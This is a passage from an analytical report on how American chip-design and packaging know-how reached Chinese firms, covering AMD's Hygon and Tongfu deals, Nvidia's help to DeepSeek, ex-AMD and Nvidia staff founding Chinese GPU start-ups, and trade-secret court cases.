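The leaders cited their own inventions from an area more often when it had more direct competitors. They also made more use of teams with members in other places, especially at their main research site. In the areas with the most direct competitors, an invention received 1.72 self-citations on average, compared with 0.52 in those with the fewest. The total number of citations, a common measure of an invention's quality, did not differ significantly. Nearby universities and government laboratories made no clear difference, so the companies seem to have been reacting to rivals rather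 than to neighbours in general.

Another possible explanation is that companies near competitors were learning from them and passing the lessons on internally. Alcácer and Zhao tested this by comparing citations within and across areas. For every citation to a firm outside their industry, companies made 1.47 citations to firms in the same industry that were elsewhere, but only 0.87 to those that were local. If local learning explained the result, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. The published version concludes that close internal links are associated with less use of a company's knowledge by nearby competitors.

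Studies of joint ventures deal more directly with what Chinese companies gained. *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) used official data on all international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007. It found that technology reached both the Chinese partner and other Chinese firms in the same industry, and that the effect on those other firms was perhaps twice as large as the effect from wholly foreign-owned companies. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2020) found that Chinese carmakers tended to be good at the same things as the joint ventures they were linked to by ownership or location. Shared suppliers and workers moving between firms were important channels for this knowledge.

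These findings strongly suggest that some know-how leaks from foreign firms in China, but they can't be used to estimate how much leaks from a chip research centre. A Chinese partner in a joint venture has a right to see inside the business, and a wholly owned centre has no such partner. Much of what neighbouring firms learn from a factory about quality and management is also unrelated to its design secrets.

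### How well patents and job histories measure leakage

Patents are public, so a company that cites one may have learned from it lawfully, while a company that has stolen a design has good reason not to cite it. Patent examiners also add many citations, about 66% of those on an average US patent according to research that Alcácer and Zhao cite. Both studies addressed this by running tests on the inventors' own citations. A more basic limitation is that self-citation measures how much a company uses its own invention, not how many engineers left or what they explained to their new colleagues.

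Patent data also leaves out the kinds of know-how that matter most at these centres. Companies rarely patent a test plan or a trick for getting signals to arrive on time, partly because they would have to publish it. In the 1990s few Chinese companies filed US patents, so knowledge that reached them would seldom have shown up in this data.

Researchers can trace know-how by following people from job to job, either by matching inventors' names across companies' patents or by reading online profiles. Matching names misses engineers who never patent anything, probably including most of those who do verification and layout. It also produces errors in China, where many people share a name once a patent office has written it in the Latin alphabet. Profiles cover more kinds of job, but people write them to impress employers and may leave out an awkward move. LinkedIn also shut its last Chinese service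 in 2023. Even a perfect job history shows only that someone moved. The new employer may have hired the engineer for ordinary skills that a Chinese university or another Chinese company could have taught.

### Why the controls may have changed the picture

All the statistical evidence in this section predates the export controls of October 2022, which may have changed both the motive and the opportunity to copy. In 2002, Intel's staff in China asked why anyone would steal software that ran only on Intel chips when customers could buy the chips. Since 2022, Chinese customers have often been unable to buy the best American AI chips, so a Chinese company that can imitate part of an Nvidia product now has a protected market. It may also have government support, in which case the imitation does not have to make a profit.

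Chinese companies are also better able to use what they learn now. Zhao's interviewees felt safe partly because local firms lacked experience, but it would be rash to assume that the engineers who now design AI processors at Huawei lack it.

The opportunity to leak know-how, however, may have shrunk, because Nvidia's Chinese engineers now have less access to chip samples and low-level software. These restrictions can also make the work duller. If experienced engineers leave for Chinese employers as a result, Nvidia will have protected its newest designs but sped up the loss of what those engineers learned earlier.

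## What have chip firms handed over deliberately?

The best-documented transfers of American chip know-how to China were deliberate. In 2016, AMD licensed processor technology to a joint venture with the Chinese company THATIC and sold most of its chip packaging business to another Chinese company, Tongfu Microelectronics. Nvidia later helped the AI company DeepSeek use Nvidia's chips more efficiently. These were business arrangements rather than by-products of running a research centre, but they passed on much the same kinds of know-how. AMD's partner has since described what it learned.

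### AMD's joint venture with THATIC

When Lisa Su became AMD's chief executive in October 2014, the company was short of cash and some analysts expected it to go bankrupt. Three weeks later she flew to Beijing, where a vice minister urged her to work with China, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019).

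AMD signed the joint venture with THATIC (Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment) in February 2016 and announced it that April. *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) described THATIC as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD would supply chip designs and "significant engineering and other technical resources", while THATIC would supply the money and the rest of the engineering. THATIC later became Hygon Information Technology. By the end of 2018, its largest shareholder was Sugon, a supercomputer maker that also supplied the Chinese military.

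The venture was to make server processors using x86, the set of basic instructions that most servers and personal computers run on. Nearly all x86 processors come from Intel or AMD. If a Chinese company could make them, customers could buy its processors without having to rewrite their software.

The partners set up two companies in Chengdu:

| Company | Owners | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics | AMD 51%, THATIC 49% | Held the x86 licence and arranged production |
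| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design | THATIC 70%, AMD 30% | Designed the products and sold them |

AMD makes x86 chips under a patent agreement with Intel and could not simply give those rights to an outsider. According to WikiChip, a reference site on processors, AMD was licensing x86 "mainly" to itself because it owned most of the production company. The Chinese majority in the design company let the partners present the finished processors as Chinese. Current and former security officials told O'Keeffe and Spegele they believed AMD had chosen this structure to get around US regulations. AMD said it had business and technical reasons for the structure and had meant it to comply with the regulations.

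AMD's 51% stake gave it less control than a majority stake usually would. AMD did not treat either company as a subsidiary in its accounts, according to its annual report for 2019. Hygon did treat the production company as a subsidiary, according to its *关于海光信息技术股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的第二轮审核问询函之回复报告* (2022), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange before Hygon sold shares there. Hygon also provided all of the production company's working capital, and the annual budget and accounts needed the votes of three-quarters of its directors.

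### What AMD licensed

The first agreement, in February 2016, gave the venture "certain" AMD intellectual property for $293 million, payable over several years as technical milestones were met. AMD would also receive a royalty on the chips sold. A second agreement, in March 2017, covered development work and more intellectual property. AMD recorded $86 million from it in 2018, after completing all the technology milestones. AMD also sold the venture other services, mainly in research and development.

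AMD does not say what technology the second agreement covered, but Hygon's figures suggest that it was probably GPU technology. In its reply to the exchange, Hygon says that the production company owed AMD $71 million in licence fees for CPUs and GPUs, and that the design company owed AMD $309 million, for a total of $380 million. AMD's figures of $293 million and $86 million add up to almost the same amount, $379 million.

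If so, the deal matters more for AI than most people arguing about it implied. O'Keeffe and Spegele wrote about x86 processors and supercomputers and did not mention GPUs. But Hygon later sold an accelerator, a processor for AI and scientific computing, through the two companies it owned with AMD.

Hygon sent samples of the venture's first CPU to a customer in August 2017, 18 months after the first agreement, and began selling the chip in May 2018. Burt (2018) reported in *Chinese Chip Maker Hygon Builds x86 Chips Modeled on AMD Epyc Design* that the processors, named Dhyana, closely followed AMD's Epyc server chips and used the same Zen core, the part of the chip that carries out instructions. AMD had removed features that would have required an export licence, such as its encryption technology.

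A new server processor usually takes several years to design, so Hygon clearly started from something close to a finished product. A company can sell a licensed chip without understanding it, but Hygon told the exchange that it had gone through the whole process of designing a high-end processor, and largely mastered each core step, while developing its first CPU from AMD's technology. It said it had also built a design team and a development platform for later chips.

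Stolen files tend to lack this kind of know-how. Britain's bomb designers came home from Los Alamos knowing mainly what they had personally done there, and Hygon's engineers had now gained similar first-hand knowledge by taking a server processor from design to sale with AMD's help. They had relevant earlier experience too, as at least three of the seven people Hygon named as its core technical staff in 2022 had left Sugon to join it in 2016.

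Hygon had a motive to exaggerate its contribution to the first processor, because the exchange had asked how much of it was Hygon's own work, while AMD had a motive to understate it. Responding to the Journal's investigation, AMD said it had taken steps to protect its intellectual property and prevent reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*. The companies could both be right, since AMD might have supplied the Zen core in a form that was hard to read while Hygon's engineers learned how to build, verify and test a chip around it.

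### The dispute in Washington

AMD said it had briefed the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies starting in 2015, and that none had objected. It said Commerce had told it, before it transferred anything, that the technology was not restricted. AMD also argued that the chips were less powerful than other American products then on sale in China.

Defense officials were not satisfied with AMD's assurance that it was transferring nothing state-of-the-art, because they had learned of a presentation in China in which the partners said the deal could make the country a leader in processors. They tried repeatedly to get AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. AMD replied that CFIUS had no authority over this kind of joint venture, and the Treasury, which leads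 the committee, eventually agreed.

In June 2017 the Commerce Department wrote to AMD that it suspected the deal violated export controls, and AMD replied that it was complying with all the rules. O'Keeffe and Spegele report no penalty and no finding that AMD had broken the law. AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, said their article contained "several factual errors and omissions", but the newspaper stood by its reporting, according to Fortune (2019).

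On this evidence, the transfer falls into the legal gap. AMD removed the parts that would have needed an export licence and told the government what it was doing, and officials who disliked the result had no clear rule to apply. Two members of Congress proposed one in November 2017, in a bill that would have let CFIUS review more joint ventures abroad. Many companies opposed it, and Congress left the provision out of the law it passed in August 2018, when Hygon was already selling processors.

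### The Entity List

On 24 June 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) put Sugon, Hygon, both joint venture companies and a computing institute owned by the Chinese military on the Entity List. From that day, anyone sending them any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse.

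The case against Hygon was mostly about Sugon. BIS said that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers and was one of three organisations leading China's development of exascale supercomputers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. BIS judged that Hygon and the two joint venture companies posed a significant risk because of their links to Sugon. It called Sugon the majority owner of Hygon, but Hygon's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022), the announcement of its share listing, puts Sugon's stake at 36.44% at the time.

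AMD owned 51% of one of the companies on the list, and now needed a licence to send that company controlled technology or even ordinary American parts.

The restrictions probably stopped less than they seem to have. Su told Tom's Hardware at a trade show in 2019 that AMD was not licensing any more chip designs to the venture, so it was already limited to the first generation of Zen. AMD had also completed the milestones of the 2017 agreement in 2018. The listing did end AMD's technical support, and O'Keeffe and Spegele wrote at the time that, without it, Hygon might not even be able to keep making its existing chips.

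### What Hygon did without AMD

Hygon's listing announcement says that AMD stopped providing technical services after June 2019, but that nothing had prevented Hygon from using the technology it had already licensed. Hygon developed later products itself. The licence also lets AMD use any intellectual property that Hygon derives from AMD's technology. Hygon thinks AMD is unlikely to do so, because AMD has since moved on to newer designs.

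| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 379 | US restrictions; first samples of the second CPU |
| 2020 | 1,022 | First sales of the second CPU |
| 2021 | 2,310 | First large-scale sales of the accelerator; first annual profit |
| 2022 | 5,125 | Shares listed in Shanghai |
| 2023 | 6,012 | Net profit of 1.26 billion yuan |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Sun and Wang (2024), analysts at a Chinese stockbroker. Growth continued after that. Hygon's annual report for 2025, *海光信息技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), lists dividends of 557 million yuan, or 21.88% of the year's net profit, which implies a profit of about 2.5 billion yuan.

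The only three products that Hygon had on the market by the end of 2021 all relied on technology or help from before the restrictions. Hygon sent out samples of its second CPU in June 2019, the same month that BIS acted, so its engineers must have done most of the design while AMD could still legally help. The accelerator went on sale in 2021, and if the 2017 agreement did cover GPUs, AMD had delivered its part by 2018. The table therefore doesn't show that Hygon could do without AMD in those early years.

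Hygon's growth since 2022 is better evidence that it can develop chips alone, but sales are a poor measure of engineering ability. Many Chinese customers want domestic processors for political reasons or because they fear losing access to American ones, and companies related to Hygon accounted for 66% of its revenue in 2021. The main evidence on performance is Hygon's own comparison of one of its CPUs with six Intel server chips from 2020. It found only a small gap, but Hygon had chosen which Intel chips to include.

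Hygon did not rely on AMD's technology alone. From 2019 to 2021, it spent 3.5 billion yuan on research and development, which was 95% of its revenue and more than the licence fees it had agreed to pay AMD. The American restrictions also caused it trouble. Some suppliers of chip-design (EDA) software had not renewed their contracts by 2022, and Hygon warned investors that replacing them would be expensive. It had previously bought several ready-made circuit blocks from foreign companies, including the ones that connect a processor to its memory. For its newer chips, it got these blocks from Chinese suppliers, commissioned them or designed them itself.

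Some people in the industry thought from the start that Washington was exaggerating. According to TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019), Hygon's partners were passing off imported technology as a domestic breakthrough, and the deal did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips. That was a reasonable view of the first Dhyana processor. It fits the later record less well, because a company that had merely relabelled AMD's chips would have struggled to release new products once AMD stopped helping. But Hygon still depended on outside foundries and, at least until 2022, on foreign design software, so the restrictions could affect it through its suppliers even though its engineers kept what they had learned.

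### AMD's packaging plants and Tongfu

AMD made its other Chinese deal of 2016 in April, when it sold 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million. It kept the remaining 15%. China's state semiconductor fund provided roughly three-quarters of the money, according to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026).

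The plants needed AMD's technology to keep running, so AMD licensed it to them. American investors learned from AMD's filing that the licence was perpetual and irrevocable, but AMD did not publish the agreement. Wilcox found more detail in a reply that Tongfu gave to China's securities regulator in December 2016:

- The joint ventures pay no royalties, and the licence survives even if AMD sells its remaining shares.
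- They may use the technology only at the Suzhou and Penang plants, and may not transfer the licence to anyone else.
- They may use it to serve "AMD and other customers".

The Chinese side therefore acquired working factories and the right to use the methods used there. This avoids most of the difficulties that people had when copying bombs and aircraft, because a buyer doesn't need everything in writing if the machines are already running and the staff stay.

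CFIUS did not review the sale, which looked like a chip designer shedding low-margin factory work. Packaging has since become much more important, because makers of AI processors now combine several dies and stacks of memory in a single package. BIS responded in 2025 with a list of approved packaging companies. Since April of that year, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips packaged by a company not on the list. No company from mainland China is on it, and the Penang plant cannot be added because its parent is Chinese.

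That rule can affect which advanced chips the two plants handle. It does not restrict how they use AMD's techniques on other work, and Wilcox argues that no other American rule does either. An irrevocable licence binds only AMD, so the government could still put Tongfu on the Entity List, as it did with Hygon. A listing would cut off new equipment and advice but leave the plants with the methods they already use. It would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $660 million in all of 2019. Wilcox thinks no other supplier could take over that volume.

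The transfer of technology under the licence is documented, but any benefit to Huawei is only suspected. In its 2016 reply, Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. It has also declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI processors. But Wilcox found no public filing that shows the plants using AMD's technology for anyone except AMD.

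The licensed technology was also fairly ordinary. Packaging was a mature, high-volume business in 2016, and TSMC packages AMD's own advanced AI accelerator, the MI300X. Wilcox replies that a company must master the older processes before it can attempt the newer ones. That is plausible, but it means AMD gave Tongfu the groundwork for its present ambitions, not its most advanced methods.

### Nvidia's help for DeepSeek

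A chip firm can also pass on know-how without licensing a design, by showing a customer how to get more out of its products. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US commerce secretary that Nvidia had done this for DeepSeek (House Select Committee on China, 2026). His letter relies on records that Nvidia produced at the committee's request.

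According to Moolenaar, the records show that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" helped DeepSeek achieve large gains in training efficiency. He quotes them as attributing these gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and noting that DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800 chips. Moolenaar concludes that Nvidia enabled DeepSeek to reach near-frontier performance on chips the United States had meant to be a bottleneck.

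The quotations are weaker evidence than they appear. Both phrases also occur in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, where DeepSeek credits its own co-design, so Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's description. The letter also mentions improvements to R1, DeepSeek's later reasoning model, but the GPU-hours it quotes are for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Moolenaar may have seen fuller records of what Nvidia's engineers did, but the passages he quotes do not identify any change they made.

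The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the rules of October 2023 restricted them, but by the time it received Nvidia's help, buying more would have required an American licence. Whether the help itself required a licence depends on what the engineers disclosed.

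Moolenaar did not claim that Nvidia knew of any military connection. DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist, and he wrote that Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". The evidence he cites for military use came later, including a study of Chinese procurement records from October 2025. Since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, the Chinese military could have adopted them without a special relationship with the company. He argued more broadly that an exporter cannot reliably tell which Chinese customers will end up serving the military.

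Nvidia answered only the military part, saying that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. In the statement as Reuters quoted it, Nvidia neither denied helping DeepSeek nor described the help. In the records, Nvidia says the relationship is meant to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products. The second aim has some support, because Nvidia later improved its communication software in a way that eased a problem DeepSeek had reported.

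Neither Moolenaar nor Reuters says where the engineers worked. They could have been in Beijing or Shanghai, where Nvidia has support and software teams. They could equally have been in California, advising DeepSeek by email and video call, in which case closing the Shanghai office would not have stopped them. The episode is good evidence that a chip firm's advice can help a Chinese AI company, but we can't infer much from it about research centres in particular.

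### Efficiency as extra computing power

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Dividing 2.788 million GPU-hours among them gives about 1,361 hours per chip, or 57 days.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that outside advice had cut the hours needed by 20%. Without it, the same training would have taken 3.485 million GPU-hours, and the cluster would have been busy for 71 days. In general, if advice saves a fraction *s* of the hours, the same chips can do this many times as much work:

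1 / (1 − *s*)

A 20% saving in computing time lets the same chips do 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times the work. For DeepSeek, that would have been equivalent to adding 512 H800s to its 2,048. A 10% saving would have been equivalent to adding about 228 chips, and a 50% saving to doubling the cluster. In 2024 BIS would normally have refused a licence to ship 512 H800s to China, but engineers could have provided the same computing power through a few weeks of meetings and shared code.

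The true figure for Nvidia's help is not public and could be much smaller than 20%. Much of V3's efficiency came from DeepSeek's design of the model. For example, V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculations needed. DeepSeek's engineers were also unusually good at the kind of tuning Nvidia helped with, and might have found the same improvements later on their own. In that case, Nvidia's advice saved them some time but did not permanently increase what their chips could do.

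Extra efficiency can also be less flexible than extra chips, because an improvement tuned to one model may do little for the next, while a company can use 512 more chips for anything. Each round of tuning tends to find less to improve than the last. But a general improvement helps on every chip the company owns, so it is worth more to a company with 20,000 chips than to one with 2,000. Others can copy it at almost no cost. DeepSeek published many of V3's methods, and American developers could then use them too.

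## What happened when engineers left for Chinese competitors?

Former staff of American chip firms' Chinese offices founded two of China's best-known AI chip designers. The founders of MetaX came from AMD's research centre in Shanghai, and the founder of Moore Threads used to run Nvidia's business in China. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) lists both among the "four little dragons" of Chinese GPU design, along with Biren and Enflame. Neither AMD nor Nvidia is known to have sued any of the four for stealing its designs.

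### MetaX and AMD's Shanghai centre

MetaX is the clearest example of a research centre training a future competitor. Its draft prospectus of June 2025 sets out the founders' careers. Chen Weiliang, the chairman and chief executive, worked for AMD in Shanghai from January 2007 to August 2020 and was a senior director there. The two chief technology officers, Peng Li and Yang Jian, were both AMD fellows, a rank AMD reserves for its most senior engineers. Peng left in September 2020. Yang left in November 2019 and spent ten months at Huawei and its chip company, HiSilicon, before joining the other two. None of the three has permanent residence abroad, and they built their careers in Shanghai, so they had not brought their skills home from America.

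Chen also brought a group of former AMD colleagues into management, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Three more sat on MetaX's supervisory board in 2025: a project manager, a research and development manager, and Wang Ding, who had been a verification architect at AMD for eight years. Counting Chen and Peng, at least five of these people left the Shanghai centre between August and November 2020. Because they left so close together, they probably took more know-how with them than five people leaving independently would have.

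MetaX introduced its first chip, the N100, in April 2023, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. That was 31 months after the company started. Hygon, which had a licence to AMD's processor designs, had samples of its first chip 18 months after signing the licence. The gap gives a rough idea of how much longer an experienced team needs without a design to start from, though the two milestones aren't quite the same. MetaX's C500, which can train AI models as well as run them, followed in February 2024. By June 2026 the company was selling the C500's successor, the C600, in volume.

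MetaX's expertise did not all come from AMD. Chen managed GPU design at two other companies in Shanghai from 2003 to 2006, before joining AMD. MetaX also hired from Chinese companies. Its four core technical staff are Peng and Yang, along with a research manager from HiSilicon and a graphics engineer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### Moore Threads and Nvidia's China business

Most of Moore Threads' founders came from the commercial side of Nvidia, though people often describe it as a company of former Nvidia engineers. According to the company's November 2025 prospectus, Zhang Jianzhong was a global vice president of Nvidia and its general manager for Greater China from April 2006 to September 2020, after working for HP and Dell in China. Of his three co-founders, Zhou Yuan had been a senior marketing director at Nvidia and Wang Dong a sales director. Only Zhang Yubo had designed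 GPUs there, as an architect from 2013 to 2017, and he then spent almost three years at the self-driving car company Pony AI.

The other three knew which customers buy from Nvidia, what they complain about, and how the company gets programmers to depend on its software. Export controls on chip technology are largely irrelevant to this knowledge, because it isn't about how to make a chip. It was probably still valuable. Moore Threads designed its platform, MUSA, so that programmers could easily reuse code written for Nvidia's. Zhang Xinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that analysts see the influence of the founder's background in the company's strategy, which closely follows Nvidia's. An outsider could have copied much of that strategy by watching Nvidia, though perhaps not as quickly.

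The engineering managers have more varied backgrounds. Yang Shangshan, the head of software, was a GPU architect at Nvidia from 2012 to October 2020, probably in Shanghai, where he had worked before. The head of chip development previously worked at two Chinese companies, Vimicro and Horizon Robotics. Chang Yubao, who runs verification, spent seven years in Beijing as a technical support manager for Cadence, the American maker of chip-design software. Someone in that job sees how a wide range of customers test their chips, so an American firm can train a future verification chief in China even if it designs no chips there.

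The prospectus also shows how hard it can be to follow people from one company to another. Moore Threads was registered in June 2020, three months before Zhang Jianzhong left Nvidia, but until late 2023 his wife held his shares and appeared in official records as chairwoman and general manager. The company told investors that she had never worked there. Zhou's elder sister held Zhou's stake and board seat in the same way. A wish to avoid non-compete agreements would not fully explain the arrangement, which lasted three years, because Chinese law limits those agreements to two years after an employee leaves. Someone who searched the company register in 2021 for former Nvidia executives would not have found either founder.

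By 2025 Moore Threads had released four generations of GPUs. Its products ranged from gaming graphics cards to the S5000, an AI card that customers can combine in clusters of 10,000 or more. It announced another generation that December, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Nvidia Billionaire Unveils New AI Chips After China IPO Debut* (2025).

### Did former Nvidia staff in China found Biren?

US senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren used Biren as their example of what an Nvidia centre in Shanghai might lead to. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, they wrote that Biren "was founded by former NVIDIA employees based in the PRC", citing a Reuters article from September 2022.

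Accounts of Biren's listing do not support this. According to The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026), Biren's co-founders include Zhang Wen, a former president of the facial recognition company SenseTime, and Jiao Guofang, who had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei. A stockbroker's report, *壁仞科技 (06082)* (2026), traces the founding team to AMD, Huawei and other large companies. Biren's chief GPU architect, Hong Zhou, had held the same post at HiSilicon.

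Biren does have a connection with Nvidia, but it seems to have been made in the United States. aifun.cc's *Biren Technology rings the bell for listing*, which is not a strong source, describes an executive whose career fits Hong's. This person was a principal architect at Nvidia and later chief architect at Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. The same profile says that Biren's chief operating officer, Zhang Linglan, studied in California and then worked for AMD, Samsung's American research centre, and a centre in Austin, Texas, run by "Higon", apparently Hygon under another spelling. If this is right, both executives worked at Chinese companies' research centres in the United States.

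A third co-founder, Xu Lingjie, left in 2023, according to The Day After AI's *Biren Technology Raises $207M for AI Chips Ahead of HK IPO*. Some profiles list Nvidia among Xu's earlier employers, which may be where the claim began. But having one former Nvidia employee among the founders is very different from what the senators described, which fits Moore Threads much better.

The mistake matters for policy because a company founded by Nvidia's staff in China would be evidence for restricting Nvidia's offices there. Biren is not such evidence, since a SenseTime executive built it with engineers from Huawei, AMD and Qualcomm.

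Biren announced its first GPU in 2022 and claimed it had set a world record for computing power. The United States restricted exports to the company a year later, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026). Biren now sells the BR106 and the BR166, which joins two BR106 dies in one package. Its 2024 revenue was 337 million yuan, or about $48 million.

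Enflame, the remaining "dragon", has one founder of each kind. Zhao Lidong worked in Silicon Valley and then helped AMD build up its research in China. He left in 2014 for Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip company, and started Enflame in 2018 with Zhang Yalin, a former engineering manager at AMD's Shanghai centre. Enflame released its first AI accelerator in 2019 and has sold several generations since.

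| Person | Chinese company | Post at American firm | Place of work | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Weiliang | MetaX | AMD, senior director | Shanghai | August 2020 |
| Peng Li | MetaX | AMD, fellow | Shanghai | September 2020 |
| Yang Jian | MetaX | AMD, fellow | Shanghai | November 2019 |
| Zhang Jianzhong | Moore Threads | Nvidia, head of Greater China | China | September 2020 |
| Zhou Yuan | Moore Threads | Nvidia, senior marketing director | Probably China | September 2020 |
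| Wang Dong | Moore Threads | Nvidia, sales director | Probably China | March 2019 |
| Zhang Yubo | Moore Threads | Nvidia, GPU architect | Not confirmed | November 2017 |
| Yang Shangshan | Moore Threads | Nvidia, GPU architect | Probably Shanghai | October 2020 |
| Jiao Guofang | Biren | Qualcomm, post not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Hong Zhou | Biren | Nvidia, principal architect (probable) | Probably United States | Not confirmed |
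| Zhang Linglan | Biren | AMD, GPU architect | Probably United States | Not confirmed |
| Zhao Lidong | Enflame | AMD, senior director | United States and China | 2014 |
| Zhang Yalin | Enflame | AMD, engineering manager | Shanghai | Not confirmed |

Most of the public argument has been about Nvidia's Shanghai office, but AMD's has the stronger record of producing engineers who became founders.

### Would these companies have succeeded anyway?

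The founders' experience clearly helped. It is much harder to show that the companies, or something like them, would not exist without it.

China's most important AI chip designers did not come out of American firms. Huawei designs its Ascend processors at HiSilicon, and two brothers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded Cambricon, another leading supplier. China would have had an AI chip industry even if AMD had never opened an office in Shanghai, though it might have had fewer, and perhaps weaker, firms.

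The start-ups also raised a lot of money. Thirty-eight investors put 5.2 billion yuan (about $740 million) into Moore Threads in December 2024, and MetaX raised 8.6 billion yuan in two rounds early in 2025. Moore Threads needed the money because it lost nearly 6 billion yuan between 2022 and late 2025, according to The Edge Singapore. Duncan Clark of the consultancy BDA China told the same outlet that the company was "a domestic substitution play" that could use its founder's knowledge of the industry, but could also win contracts because the government was asking companies to buy Chinese chips. The effects of experience and money are hard to separate, since a founder who has run Nvidia's China business will find it easier to raise money.

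American policy then removed much of the competition. The Next Web's *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%* attributes the company's growth to the gap that Nvidia left in China. Revenue rose 147% to 1.74 billion yuan (about $250 million) in the first half of 2026, and the company nearly broke even. However, the controls can't explain why the founders left, because all four companies began between 2018 and 2020, before the October 2022 rules.

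Sales in a protected market are weak evidence of what the engineers learned at AMD or Nvidia, and analysts' opinions are not much better. Li Hui of Huajin Securities attributed MetaX's position to its "AMD gene", according to *AI Chipmaker MetaX Shares Soars 700% on Shanghai Debut*, but Li's report came out just before the shares went on sale, when an American pedigree was a selling point.

The evidence is also skewed towards companies that succeed, because they publish prospectuses describing their founders' careers, while most of those that fail leave few records. Xiangdixian, a GPU designer in Chongqing, reportedly told its staff in August 2024 that it was ending all their contracts, and a list of successful founders would miss everyone who worked there. Nobody has published the number of engineers who left AMD's or Nvidia's Chinese offices, or how many of them went to Chinese chip companies.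 Without those figures, one can't say whether MetaX is typical or rare.

The incentive to leave has grown. In mid-2025, 700 ordinary employees of Moore Threads held 7.5% of the company through share schemes. The listing diluted their stake to about 6.4%, but the company was worth 336 billion yuan that December, so their holdings averaged about 31 million yuan each, or more than $4 million. They cannot sell for three years, and individual holdings vary widely. Nvidia's shares have also made many of its employees rich, but an engineer in Shanghai now has well-publicised examples of people who did better by leaving.

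### Microsoft's Beijing laboratory

Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, is the best-known foreign training ground for Chinese technology founders, though it had nothing to do with chips. Tang Xiaoou, who led a computer vision group there, later founded SenseTime. Wang Jian, one of the laboratory's senior managers, left for Alibaba and started the company's cloud computing business.

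The senators cited this laboratory as a precedent and said that Microsoft and Intel had together "helped seed a generation of Chinese startups". The claim is well supported for Microsoft. For Intel, they cited an article about its venture capital arm, which had invested in 43 Chinese technology companies. Those investments are not evidence of what engineers learned at Intel's own laboratory.

Microsoft's researchers also published much of their best work, so people who left took research skill and contacts more than secrets. A chip centre is different because its most useful knowledge is usually confidential. But in both cases the effect can take a long time to appear. SenseTime began in 2014, sixteen years after the laboratory opened, and MetaX began fourteen years after AMD's Shanghai centre opened.

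### What courts found in the manufacturing cases

Courts have dealt with many more leaks from chip factories than from design offices. A manufacturing process has hundreds of recorded steps and settings that prosecutors can compare with a competitor's. The factory cases show that know-how can reach China from almost anywhere.

Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts forbade Liang to disclose its secrets and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By the time the Supreme Court upheld these orders in August 2015, Samsung was already mass-producing the generation of chips TSMC had worried about. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry, which began producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and more advanced 7-nanometre chips by 2022.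 No court has found that he took TSMC's secrets there. His career is probably the strongest evidence that one person can make a large difference, although SMIC also had thousands of other engineers, American machines and heavy state support.

In South Korea, prosecutors accused a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim of passing the company's 18-nanometre memory technology to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. A Seoul trial court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of memory. They alleged that one of the ten had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand, and that CXMT had also obtained technology belonging to SK Hynix, Samsung's main rival, through a supplier.

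A separate SK Hynix case is more relevant to research centres because it involved the company's Shanghai office. A Chinese employee who had worked there printed thousands of pages of technical material shortly before leaving for Huawei in 2022. A South Korean court sentenced her to 18 months in prison in November 2024, again at first instance. The office had restricted USB drives and kept printing records, which helped investigators afterwards but did not stop her from taking the paper.

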